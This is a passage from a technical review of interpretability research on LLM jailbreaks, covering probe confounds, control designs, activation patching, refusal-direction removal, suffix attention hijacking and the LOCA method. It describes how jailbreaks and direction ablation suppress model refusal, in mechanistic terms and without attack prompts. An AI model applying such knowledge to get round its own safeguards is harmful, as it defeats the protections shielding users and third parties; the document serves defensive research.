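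Comparisons between prompts with the same outcome also avoid the problem. In Lin and colleagues' Llama 2 7B results, successful suffix prompts average 50% of the way and successful rewrites 68%, a difference that the shared outcome cannot explain. LLaVA answers both harmless and jailbroken inputs, yet the first component separates them. It is less clear what that component tracks, because the harmless inputs in the shift measurements came from general benchmarks such as ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and differ from the harmful requests in subject and wording as well as in harm.

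## Whether the picture shows harm or wording

Premise 1 requires an axis that tracks something relevant to refusal, and researchers often treat good separation as evidence that they have one. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, trained probes on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes reached 99% on one benchmark and 83% and 84% on two others, measured by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The paper concludes that the hidden states already contain safety-relevant information in linearly separable form.

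That conclusion does not follow if the two lists of prompts also differ in wording, because a classifier could then tell them apart by vocabulary or sentence form alone.

### Probes that learned the wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this possibility in steps. They combined one harmful collection with one harmless one, recorded the last layer's hidden state at the last token, and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin. They then changed the test prompts:

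| Test prompts | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| held back from the training collections | over 98% |
| Dolly, an unseen harmless collection | 79% to 95% |
| HarmBench, an unseen harmful collection | 0% to 31% |
| AdvBench, an unseen harmful collection | 0% to 43% |
| harmful prompts with the harmful content replaced | 8% to 37% |
| the same replacements, paraphrased | 83% to 100% |

The tests on unseen collections covered seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were trained on Alpaca's harmless instructions and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On HarmBench and AdvBench, they scored below chance because they labelled most of the harmful prompts harmless.

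A badly placed threshold could produce some of these figures even if harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones, but it cannot explain all of them. After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probes for six of the seven models flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the HarmBench prompts. The probe for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts. Sentence form is a plausible reason, because ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would do well on the first test and fail on the harmful collections in this way.

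Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. On prompts from the same collections they were trained on, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and most exceeded 95%. A probe's high accuracy on such prompts therefore doesn't show that it has detected anything more than wording.

For the replacement test, GPT-4o swapped harmful content for harmless content but kept the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". The probes still labeled 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the sentences to change their form, the probes classified most of them correctly.

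The researchers conclude that the probes relied on sentence patterns, but traces of the original meaning may explain some of the result. They had asked GPT-4o for replacements that sounded like the originals, and one of their examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". The probed model might still have picked up the original meaning from such a phrase, and paraphrasing could have removed that trace along with the sentence pattern.

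Other tests also suggest that the probes detect wording rather than harm. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, were already 94% to 98% accurate on prompts like those they were trained on. Probes on base models, which have had no safety training, did as well as probes on the chat models made from them.

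Wang and colleagues' PCA plots show the same problem. Harmful prompts and their harmless replacements formed similar clusters, so a researcher who drew a refusal region around the harmful cluster would also have included harmless questions about bread.

### What the hidden states may still contain

A probe can rely on wording even if the model represents harm. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, one for sentence form and one for harm. The harmful training prompts are at (4, 1) and the harmless ones at (−4, −1), so the difference of means is (8, 2). A harmless replacement keeps the form of a harmful prompt and lies at (4, −1). Its score is

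$$8\times 4+2\times(-1)=30$$

and the probe flags it. The second coordinate alone would have classified every prompt correctly, but form had the larger gap in training.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of such unused information. When they asked three models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in each of four collections. Unlike the probes, these answers had not been fitted to the collections, so they could not reflect the collections' quirks in the same way. The models could still have responded to alarming words, so a test on the harmless replacements would have been more convincing.

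*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) provides better evidence, using 450 pairs of requests on the same topic and with similar phrasing. One request in each pair asks for harmful help, such as deploying malware, and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malware during an authorised investigation. For each of five models, Schwarz computed a difference of means from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts and applied it unchanged to the pairs.

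The measure of separation was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The AUC was at least 0.996 on ordinary test collections but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. Thresholds that caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests also flagged 69% to 99% of their harmless twins.

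The harmful request still scored higher than its twin along this direction in about 83% to 93% of pairs, although scores overlapped across topics. Schwarz also trained a classifier on the pairs themselves in three models, and it recovered the distinction in all three, so the hidden states contained information that the usual anchors had not isolated. His vectors took the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens, so the exact figures may not apply to plots of the last token.

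Wording alone can produce a clean separation, so the separation doesn't prove that the model represents harm. The model may still represent harm, though, even if the probe learned wording instead.

### Matched prompts and stronger comparisons

Unlike Wang and colleagues' training collections, Zheng and colleagues' "How to" questions were matched in pairs, and the harmful and harmless ones still separated. Format and length cannot explain that result, but topic might. In one pair, the harmful question is how to construct a false narrative to deceive others, and the harmless one is how to construct a sturdy bridge over a river. Words like "deceive" could identify some of the harmful questions.

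Zheng and colleagues also dropped pairs in which GPT-3.5 refused the harmless question. This removed questions with an ambiguous purpose, but it also removed cases that could have shown whether the axis tracks harm or refusal.

XSTest controls vocabulary more strictly, because its 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones share alarming words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest to train probes for four base models. He tested each probe on a type of prompt that he had excluded from training, along with its unsafe counterpart. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, which suggests that they used information beyond the words.

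On a second test set, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so Tsatsos concludes that they partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. These error rates depend heavily on the training data. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a probe trained with AdvBench flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and 64% after a second collection of harmful prompts was added to its training data.

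The instruction-end position needs the same scrutiny, because Zhao and colleagues based their harmfulness score on it. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested that score on 15 models, using harmful and harmless requests that were reworded, framed persuasively or placed in jailbreak-style wrappers. In every model, a classifier that used weighted word counts ranked these prompts by harm better than the original score.

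Trained probes at this position did about as well as classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model produces to summarise a text's meaning. This is weaker evidence than the word-count result that the probes detect wording rather than harm, because sentence embeddings also capture meaning. But it suggests that these probes added little to what another model could extract from the text.

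Mishra and colleagues also devised a test that keeps wording exactly the same. Suppose models A and B receive the same prompts, and we keep only those that one refuses and the other answers. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that a prompt A refused gets a higher score from A's hidden states than one A answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. The test statistic is

$$\Pi_{AB}=\pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1$$

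The result is 0 if both models give each prompt the same score, because whatever separates the prompts in A's favour counts equally against B, and 1 if each model's scores perfectly match its own refusals. As a reference, Mishra and colleagues scored prompts by the probability that a model's reply would begin with a typical refusal opening, which gave 0.45 and 0.49 on two sets of prompts.

Scores from the instruction-end position were largely shared across models and had little relation to each model's own decision, while scores from the template-end position followed that decision. A picture from the template-end position can therefore show more than wording, but the extra information is about whether the model will refuse, so the picture may only restate the outcome.

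The reply-inversion test is stronger evidence that the model represents harm than any of these separations, because it is causal and holds wording fixed.

### The choice of harmless prompts

*TERM* compares seven families of jailbreak with four sets of harmless prompts: general instructions, school maths problems, requests from a benchmark for chat assistants, and a mixture. The layout of the plots changes with the harmless set, even though the vectors for the jailbreaks stay the same. The paper therefore treats its plots as qualitative and says they do not establish whether the full space contains a shared safety direction.

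Refitting the axes is one cause of such changes, but a direction computed from labels has a similar problem. In the toy model, the harmful anchors are centred at (4, 0, 0) and the jailbreak is at (−1, 0, 6). Suppose the third coordinate tracks prompt length. The jailbreak's position on the line from the harmful centre to the harmless one then depends on how long the harmless anchors are:

| Harmless anchors | Centre | Jailbreak's position on the way to the harmless centre |
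|---|---|---|
| same length as the harmful ones | (−4, 0, 0) | 63% |
| longer | (−4, 0, 6) | 76% |
| shorter | (−4, 0, −6) | 4% |

The same jailbreak in the same model appears almost level with the harmful centre when the harmless anchors are short, but appears to have moved most of the way to the harmless side when they are long.

A simple way to check whether a probe detects harm is to test whether it also separates two harmless collections of prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two probes this way. The early-layer probe separated the two harmless collections better (AUC 0.866) than it separated harmful from harmless prompts (0.643), so the paper calls it substantially a topic detector. The middle-layer probe was better at separating harmful from harmless prompts (0.933), but it still separated the two harmless collections well (0.792).

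### Three labels that are easy to confuse

Studies of jailbreaks use at least three contrasts, each with its own confounds:

| Contrast | Other differences to expect | What good separation supports |
|---|---|---|
| harmful and harmless requests | topic, vocabulary, sentence form | hidden states can help detect harmful requests |
| jailbreaks and ordinary prompts | length, role-play phrases, odd characters | hidden states can help detect jailbreaks |
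| successful and failed jailbreaks | severity of the request, attack method | hidden states can help predict success |

Only the last contrast concerns why one jailbreak works and another doesn't. Lin and colleagues' suffix attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 40 of 100 requests. A perfect jailbreak detector would flag all 100 prompts, so a flagged prompt would still have a 40% chance of success. The detector could be a very useful filter without helping to explain why those 40 prompts succeeded and the other 60 failed.

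In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared jailbreaks with ordinary prompts. They collected hidden states and attention outputs from eight models and applied tensor decomposition, which reduces data with three dimensions (here prompts, token positions and coordinates) to a few components, as simpler methods do for a table. A small classifier trained on 20 components separated the two kinds of prompt well in all eight models.

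The separation appeared in early layers and in base models, including GPT-J. Base models lack the refusal training that a jailbreak is meant to defeat, so the separation there must reflect something else about the prompts. Most of the jailbreaks used personas, role-play or explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, all of which are obvious from the text. Differences in prompt length could also contribute to the separation.

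Kadali and Papalexakis explicitly decline to infer that a layer causes jailbreaks just because it separates the prompts well. But when they skipped layers that the classifier associated strongly with jailbreaks, they counted 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts as blocked, and 94 of 100 ordinary prompts still received appropriate answers.

That result does little to explain why a jailbreak overcomes refusal. The test used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety mechanisms removed, so there was little refusal left to overcome. The test also counted truncated, repetitive and incoherent replies to jailbreaks as successful defences. The results cover two kinds of bypass but not the unmodified model, so some of the 78 prompts might not have produced a harmful answer in the first place.

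### A control design for hidden-state studies

A better study would cross the request with its framing. Each harmful request gets a harmless twin on the same topic, with similar wording and length. The researcher then puts both into the same three formats:

| | Plain | Neutral text of matched length | Jailbreak framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | usual refusal | effect of added length | the jailbreak |
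| Harmless twin | usual answer | effect of added length | effect of the framing without the harm |

With $h_{HJ}$ for the harmful request in the jailbreak framing, $h_{HP}$ for its plain version, and $h_{BJ}$ and $h_{BP}$ for the harmless twin, the quantity of interest is

$$I=(h_{HJ}-h_{HP})-(h_{BJ}-h_{BP})$$

$I$ is the shift that the framing causes in the harmful request minus the shift it causes in the harmless one. In the toy model, the jailbreak shifts the harmful request by (−5, 0, 6). If the same framing shifts the harmless request from (−4, 0, 0) to (−9, 0, 6), $I$ is zero and the two requests remain 8 units apart, so the model separates harmful from harmless as well as before.

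If the framing shifts the twin to (−4, 0, 6) instead, $I$ is (−5, 0, 0) and the gap shrinks from 8 to 3, so the framing has specifically weakened the difference between the two requests. In a plot with only plain anchors, the jailbreak would appear at −1 in both cases. Repeating the calculation with the neutral versions in place of the plain ones removes the effect of length.

To study why attacks succeed, the researcher also needs several versions of the same attack on the same request, some that the model refuses and some that it answers on topic. Otherwise, the successful attacks may be the ones with milder requests. The versions should be similar in length, and off-topic replies should have their own label.

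How the data are split into training and test sets also matters. Schwarz and Tsatsos both kept matched prompts in the same set, so that a classifier was never tested on the counterpart of a prompt it had trained on. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) grouped prompts by meaning before splitting them. It also used a language model to rewrite refusable requests in the style of harmless ones, and vice versa, to reduce differences in style.

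The test set should include attack families absent from training, such as optimised suffixes if the probe was trained only on role-play. A text-only classifier should be trained and tested on the same prompts. If it predicts jailbreak success as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is no reason to look for the explanation inside the model.

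## Testing a diagnosis by changing the activations

Premise 3 claims that the shift in a jailbreak's hidden state is what stopped the refusal. A plot can't establish this, because different rules for refusing can fit the same points. In the toy model, the harmful anchors are centred at (4, 0, 0), the harmless ones at (−4, 0, 0), and the jailbreak is at (−1, 0, 6). The model might follow either of these rules:

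- Rule A: refuse if coordinate one is above 0.
- Rule B: refuse if coordinate one is above −2 and coordinate three is below 3.

Under both rules, the model refuses the harmful anchors and answers the harmless ones and the jailbreak. If we keep the jailbreak prompt the same but set coordinate one of its hidden state back to 4, the model refuses under rule A and still answers under rule B. If we instead set coordinate three back to 0, the model still answers under rule A and refuses under rule B. The move along coordinate one therefore explains the jailbreak under rule A but is a side effect under rule B, and we can distinguish these cases only by intervening.

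### Restoring refusal and breaking it

A researcher can patch activations in two directions. Copying hidden states from the refused plain request into the jailbreak run tests whether those states are sufficient to restore refusal. To test whether they are necessary for refusal, the researcher replaces them in the plain request's run with states from the jailbreak. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these denoising and noising, respectively, and warn that neither result implies the other.

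They illustrate the difference with logic gates. Suppose that refusal depends on two signals and that the jailbreak suppresses both:

| The model refuses if | Restore one signal in the jailbreak run | Suppress one signal in the plain run |
|---|---|---|
| both signals are present | it still answers | it stops refusing |
| at least one signal is present | it refuses again | it still refuses |

Each direction misses a signal that matters in one of the two cases, so a negative result from one direction is weak evidence that a signal is irrelevant. Models can also have backup components that become active when a researcher disables another component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the experiment showed only the remaining 30%.

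*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* also attributes a failed intervention to redundancy. For each of four successful jailbreaks, the experiment set to zero the three features that the jailbreak had strengthened most. None of the four replies became a refusal. Redundancy could explain this, but the jailbreaks may instead have worked by weakening features that support refusal, which zeroing the strengthened features would not restore.

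### Three ways to change a hidden state

Removal deletes the part of a hidden state that lies along a direction. With $\hat r$ the direction scaled to unit length,

$$h'=h-\hat r\hat r^\top h$$

Steering adds a multiple of a vector:

$$h'=h+\alpha r$$

If $r$ is a refusal direction, a positive $\alpha$ should make refusal more likely and a negative one less likely. Activation patching replaces a hidden state from one run with the matching state from another. A researcher can replace the whole vector or only its component along a unit vector $v$. With $h_j$ from the jailbreak and $h_o$ from the original plain request, the second version is

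$$h_j'=h_j-vv^\top h_j+vv^\top h_o$$

In the toy model, removing the direction (1, 0, 0) moves the harmful anchor (4, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0), where there are no real prompts. Steering the harmless anchor (−4, 1, 0) by (8, 0, 0) moves it to (4, 1, 0), the position of a harmful anchor. Patching the jailbreak along coordinate one, with the harmful centre as the source, moves it from (−1, 0, 6) to (4, 0, 6) and leaves the detour unchanged.

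Patching takes the size of the change from a real prompt, while in steering the researcher chooses $\alpha$. For all three methods, the researcher must also choose a layer and token. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) steers at every token position, but its best refusal vector came from the last template token at layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B and the eighth-to-last token at layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B.

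### Controls

A large enough disturbance can change a reply whatever its direction, so the first control is a random vector of equal length. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) used this control in a study of prompt injection, where inserted text gets a model to break the instructions in its system prompt. In runs where the model complied with the attack, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the last prompt token with the average state from runs where it resisted. At the most effective layer, random noise of equal length changed far fewer replies than this average did. States from benign prompts and other complying runs also had much smaller effects.

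Random vectors are a fairly weak control because they have almost no component along any particular direction the model uses. A vector with an unrelated meaning, such as the happiness direction that made Llama 2 comply with harmful instructions, is a stronger control. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends supplementing patching with patches of unrelated states, removal experiments, and tests on prompts not used to choose the intervention.

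An edit that restores refusal on a jailbreak should also be tested on a harmless request in the same framing. If the model refuses that too, the edit may have made it refuse everything. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), stronger steering increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The gap between the two refusal rates shows how selective a steering vector is.

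The edited model must also still write sensible text. If the vector is too strong, the model produces nonsense, which a judge looking for harmful content will record as a successful defence. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates hidden states within a plane, checks for nonsense using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The study also rotates states in a random plane as a control.

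Finally, the judge should read the whole reply and label refusals, harmful answers and other replies separately, as in studies that only observe hidden states.

### Removing and adding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues provided the main causal evidence for a refusal direction in experiments on 13 chat models. They removed the direction at every layer and token while each model answered 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a standard test collection. They also added the direction's vector at every token, but only at the layer it came from, while the models answered 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca.

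The models could write up to 512 tokens per reply, and replies to the harmful instructions received two scores. One was based on whether the reply contained stock refusal phrases, and the other came from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The second score helps avoid counting nonsense as compliance, since Llama Guard 2 is unlikely to classify nonsense as unsafe. Removal reduced refusals and produced unsafe replies, and addition caused refusals.

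In one of the induced refusals, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This suggests that the vector may have affected how the model assessed the request, as well as its tendency to apologise. That would be unsurprising, since the vector is a difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, and their results support this for the kinds of plain request they tested. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) covers a wider range of refusals, including cases where the prompt told the model to refuse every request, even harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, even five-dimensional subspaces did not capture refusal in these broader contexts. Refusing because a request is harmful and refusing because of an instruction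 may rely on partly different signals.

These tests also don't show whether a given jailbreak works through the direction, even when the jailbreak moves the activations that way. Suppose the toy model follows rule B. Subtracting (8, 0, 0) from a harmful anchor makes the model answer, and adding it to a harmless anchor makes the model refuse, so coordinate one passes both tests. The jailbreak also lowers coordinate one from 4 to −1. But restoring it to 4 does not bring refusal back, because the jailbreak works through coordinate three.

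To test whether a jailbreak works by suppressing the refusal direction, a researcher would have to restore the jailbreak prompt's coordinate along that direction and check whether the model then refuses. Arditi and colleagues' analysis of an optimised suffix was observational and covered one suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B. They examined attention heads, the units of an attention layer that each draw information from earlier tokens in their own way. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction contributed much less when the suffix was present, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. Random suffixes did not have this effect. This suggests how a suffix could suppress the refusal signal, but they did not test whether restoring the heads' output would restore refusal.

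### Tracing suffix attacks to the template tokens

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) took 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks of Gemma 2 2B and blocked one later part of the sequence at a time from attending to the suffix. The attacks consistently failed when they blocked the closing template tokens, but only occasionally when they blocked other parts, such as the opening of the reply.

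The suffix's link to the template tokens does more than make the model begin with a word such as "Sure". When the researchers started the reply with an affirmative opening themselves, cutting the link still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

They then tested the opposite direction with 300 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained the same harmful instruction, once in a failed attack and once in a successful one. During the failed run, they kept the prompt the same but replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens, in all layers, with those from the successful run. This made most of the failed attacks succeed. Extending the patch to the first few tokens of the reply increased the success rate only slightly.

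These attacks therefore require information to reach the template tokens, and that is usually enough for them to succeed. This is good evidence that the template tokens are the right place to look for a suffix's effect. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the hidden states for many successful suffix prompts still indicated harmfulness at the instruction-end position but did not indicate a likely refusal at the template-end position.

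The patch shows where the decisive information arrives but not what it represents, because it replaces everything that attention writes to those tokens, including information from the request itself. The main experiments were also limited to one small model and one attack algorithm.

A defence that the researchers tested on three models gives some further support. They reduced the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. On sets of attacks that originally succeeded about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% for Gemma 2 2B, 16% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 24% for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by about two points or less.

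### Role-play and a harmless twin

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) designed their interventions around matched requests. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and put both into the same role-play text. They then compared the hidden states for each pair at the request and at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn.

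Their repair vector reverses the part of the shift that is specific to harmful requests. It is the interaction $I$ from the previous section's control design, computed from average hidden states, with its sign reversed. If role-play moves the toy model's harmful request to (−1, 0, 6) and its twin to (−4, 0, 6), the repair vector is (5, 0, 0). Adding it moves the jailbreak to (4, 0, 6), which restores the contrast between the twins without changing the general effect of the role-play text.

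In successful jailbreaks, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but weakened at the start of the assistant's turn. Reversing selected changes at that later point restored refusal. This experiment tests premise 3 more directly than removing a direction from plain requests does, because it edits the activations during a jailbreak and leaves the prompt unchanged.

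The researchers first tested the repair vector on the same requests they had used to derive it, so they treat those tests as exploratory. For later tests, they used separate requests and compared two versions of a prompt that differed in one component, such as the persona or the scenario. They copied hidden states from each version into the other and checked that the model still gave useful answers to the harmless twins. In a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, they also compared selected attention heads with random groups of the same size.

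### Component scores without an intervention

Other work traces refusal to individual components by calculating how much each one contributes to the next-token scores. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used this approach on five Llama and Vicuna models and seven jailbreak methods. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues), apparently the version of that paper published at USENIX Security 2026, presents the same framework.

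They first trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts and looked for the words that best matched each end of the probe's direction. For Llama 2 7B, these were "Sorry" and "Sure". If $F_c(x)$ is the output of component $c$ on prompt $x$, and $w_-$ and $w_+$ are the weight vectors for the refusing and answering words, the component's refusal score is

$$s_c(x)=F_c(x)^\top(w_--w_+)$$

In Llama 2 7B, one attention head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal on harmful prompts, and one in layer 26 contributed most to answering on harmless prompts. He and colleagues then measured both heads on jailbreaks, with values scaled so that the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful prompts and the answering head scores 1 on harmless ones:

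| Prompts (Llama 2 7B) | Refusal head | Answering head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GPTFuzzer (mutated templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |

GCG and PAIR left the refusal head practically unchanged, and AutoDAN barely affected the answering head. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that all the jailbreaks suppress the refusal component and strengthen the answering one.

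They also found correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between changes in these heads and the probability that a probe classified a jailbreak as safe. The method itself likely produces some correlation, because the researchers chose the two words from the probe's direction and the heads' outputs feed into later hidden states. He and colleagues warn that a probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model relies on the same separation to refuse. The warning also applies to the component scores, since calculating a head's contribution does not show what would happen if that contribution changed.

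The scores count only direct contributions to the output. A head in an early layer could strongly affect the output through later heads and still score close to zero. This may partly explain why the important components appeared in later layers. Patching the heads' outputs would test this.

He et al. also tracked the components' activity throughout the reply. In one successful AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active while the model wrote an initial refusal, then weakened before the harmful answer began. An experimenter who looked only at the first token would have counted this jailbreak as a failure.

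### LOCA

The experiments so far were mostly designed to find a mechanism shared by many prompts. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, ask why one particular jailbreak succeeded. Their method, LOCA, takes a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that succeeds, then searches for a small set of changes to the jailbreak's hidden states that restores refusal.

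The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA first matches their tokens. The closing template tokens are the same in both prompts and match one to one. For the user's text, LOCA stretches the plain request to the length of the jailbreak by repeating the request's hidden states. If the request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 50, each of the 10 states appears five times. If the request is longer, LOCA skips some of its states.

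LOCA changes hidden states along directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a hidden state as a small number of active features. Researchers can interpret many of these features from the texts that activate them. Each feature has a direction $v$ in the original space, so a patch along $v$ at one token changes only that feature, at least approximately.

To choose a patch, LOCA compares the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply. Let $p_o$ be the probabilities after the original request and $p_j$ those after the jailbreak. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

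$$\mathrm{KL}(p_o\,\|\,p_j)=\sum_w p_o(w)\log\frac{p_o(w)}{p_j(w)}$$

It is zero if the probabilities are identical. Trying every feature at every token would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each patch from the gradient:

$$d(i,v)=\left[\nabla_{h_{j,i}}\mathrm{KL}(p_o\,\|\,p_j)^\top v\right]\left[(h_{o,M(i)}-h_{j,i})^\top v\right]$$

Here $h_{j,i}$ is the jailbreak's hidden state at token $i$, and $h_{o,M(i)}$ is the matching state from the plain request. The first bracket is the slope, which is how quickly the divergence changes along the feature. The second is the distance the patch would move the state. If the slope for one feature is −0.5 and the distance is 2, the predicted change is −1. A second feature with a slope of −0.1 and a distance of 4 has a predicted change of only −0.4, so LOCA picks the first.

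LOCA applies the patch with the formula for patching along a direction, runs the rest of the model and recalculates every score, because one patch can change the effect of the next. If it chooses several features at the same token, it first converts their directions into perpendicular ones so that it does not count their overlap twice. It repeats this procedure for up to 20 patches. Kumar and Ahuja count refusal as restored if the most likely first token is the one the model gave to the plain request.

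### How many patches restored refusal

The jailbreaks came from a collection of 10,800 attacks made with 35 methods. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and, according to the HarmBench judge, gave a harmful answer to the jailbreak. This left 225 eligible pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 438 for Gemma 3 27B. LOCA restored refusal, by the first-token test, in all four models they studied:

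| Model | Where LOCA generally succeeded | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | early layers | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | by layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen 3 8B | layer 22 | 10 |

Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 patches. Both average the gradient over tokens and rank the features only once, while LOCA treats tokens separately and ranks the features more than once. When Kumar and Ahuja removed these two improvements from LOCA, its results got worse, which suggests that both matter. The comparison is somewhat biased towards LOCA, because the researchers had to adapt the older methods to a task they were not designed for, and because LOCA chooses patches by their effect on the first token, which is also used to judge whether it succeeded.

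The gradient estimates were reasonably accurate. Across 28,000 patches on Llama, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in divergence was 0.81, and the errors were largest in the earliest layers.

The patch locations also changed with depth. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly chose tokens in the user's text, and by layer 15 it more often chose closing template tokens. This is consistent with the model first processing the request and later passing the result to the template tokens. Kumar and Ahuja also report a shift towards punctuation, but they count all template tokens as punctuation, so the two findings partly overlap.

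### One jailbreak in detail

As a case study, Kumar and Ahuja examined a successful AutoDAN jailbreak of Llama that asked for help acquiring firearms illegally. They applied LOCA separately at two layers:

| Layer | Token | Feature, described by the text that activates it | Change | KL divergence after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | template token that names the assistant | harmful chat requests | raised | 0.77 |
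| 11 | punctuation in the user's text | requests to generate code | lowered | 0.04 |
| 3 | part of a word in the user's text | generic text, no clear pattern | lowered | 4.03 |
| 3 | template token that names the assistant | newsletters, cookies and logins | lowered | 2.71 |
| 3 | punctuation in the user's text | chemical companies | lowered | 0.99 |
| 3 | punctuation in the user's text | chemical companies | lowered | 0.77 |
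| 3 | template token that ends the user's turn | generally harmless questions | raised | 0.40 |

Two patches at layer 11 restored refusal. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak had suppressed a feature linked to harmful requests and made the task resemble a harmless request for code. Both changes are easy to interpret, and the inference is plausible.

The explanation at layer 3 is much less clear. Refusal returned after the fifth patch, even though that patch strengthened a feature for generally harmless questions, which one would expect to make refusal less likely. The researchers suspect they misinterpreted the feature, and say that explaining early layers was slow and error-prone. The quality of the autoencoder also matters. They found Llama's features easier to interpret than Gemma 2's, probably because the training data for Llama's autoencoder included chats.

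### Whether restored refusal explains the jailbreak

LOCA's test can fail before anyone interprets the features, because the model's replies to the plain request and to the successful jailbreak sometimes begin with the same word. This happened in 102 of 1,018 eligible pairs for Llama (10.0%) and in 5.5% for Gemma 2. Many refusals begin with "I", for example, but so can a reply that gives harmful information. There is then almost no difference in the first token for LOCA to measure, and its metric can count the jailbreak as a refusal even if the rest of the reply is unchanged.

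Kumar and Ahuja used the HarmBench judge to check complete replies to 50 Llama jailbreaks. LOCA reduced harmful answers more than the older methods at every layer tested. But they ran this check after applying all 20 patches, so it doesn't show that the smaller sets of six to eight patches would have stopped the harmful answers.

A patch that restores refusal may not undo what the jailbreak did. LOCA worked about equally well when the researchers matched tokens in the user's text at random. They suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry a similar safety signal, so any of them can serve as the source. If so, a patch may restore refusal by adding a general sign of harm at a token, whether or not the jailbreak removed anything there.

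A small example shows how a sufficient patch can mislead. Suppose the model refuses if the sum of two features is above zero, and that any long prompt lowers the second feature:

| Prompt | First feature | Second feature | Sum | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 | 4 | 7 | refusal |
| Request in long neutral text | 3 | −1 | 2 | refusal |
| Jailbreak of the same length | −1 | −1 | −2 | answer |

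LOCA would patch the second feature first, because it differs more between the jailbreak and the plain request than the first feature does (by 5 rather than 4), and both have the same effect per unit. Raising the second feature to 4 gives a sum of 3, and the model refuses. The explanation would be minimal and causal, but it would identify an effect of length that also occurs in a prompt the model refuses. The first feature distinguishes the jailbreak from the neutral text.

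Using the refused long prompt as the reference solves this problem. That prompt differs from the jailbreak only in the first feature, so LOCA would restore that feature. The researcher can then run the test in reverse by copying the jailbreak's value of −1 into the neutral prompt, which lowers the sum to −2 and makes the model answer. With real jailbreaks, a failed version of the same attack with similar wording could serve as the reference.

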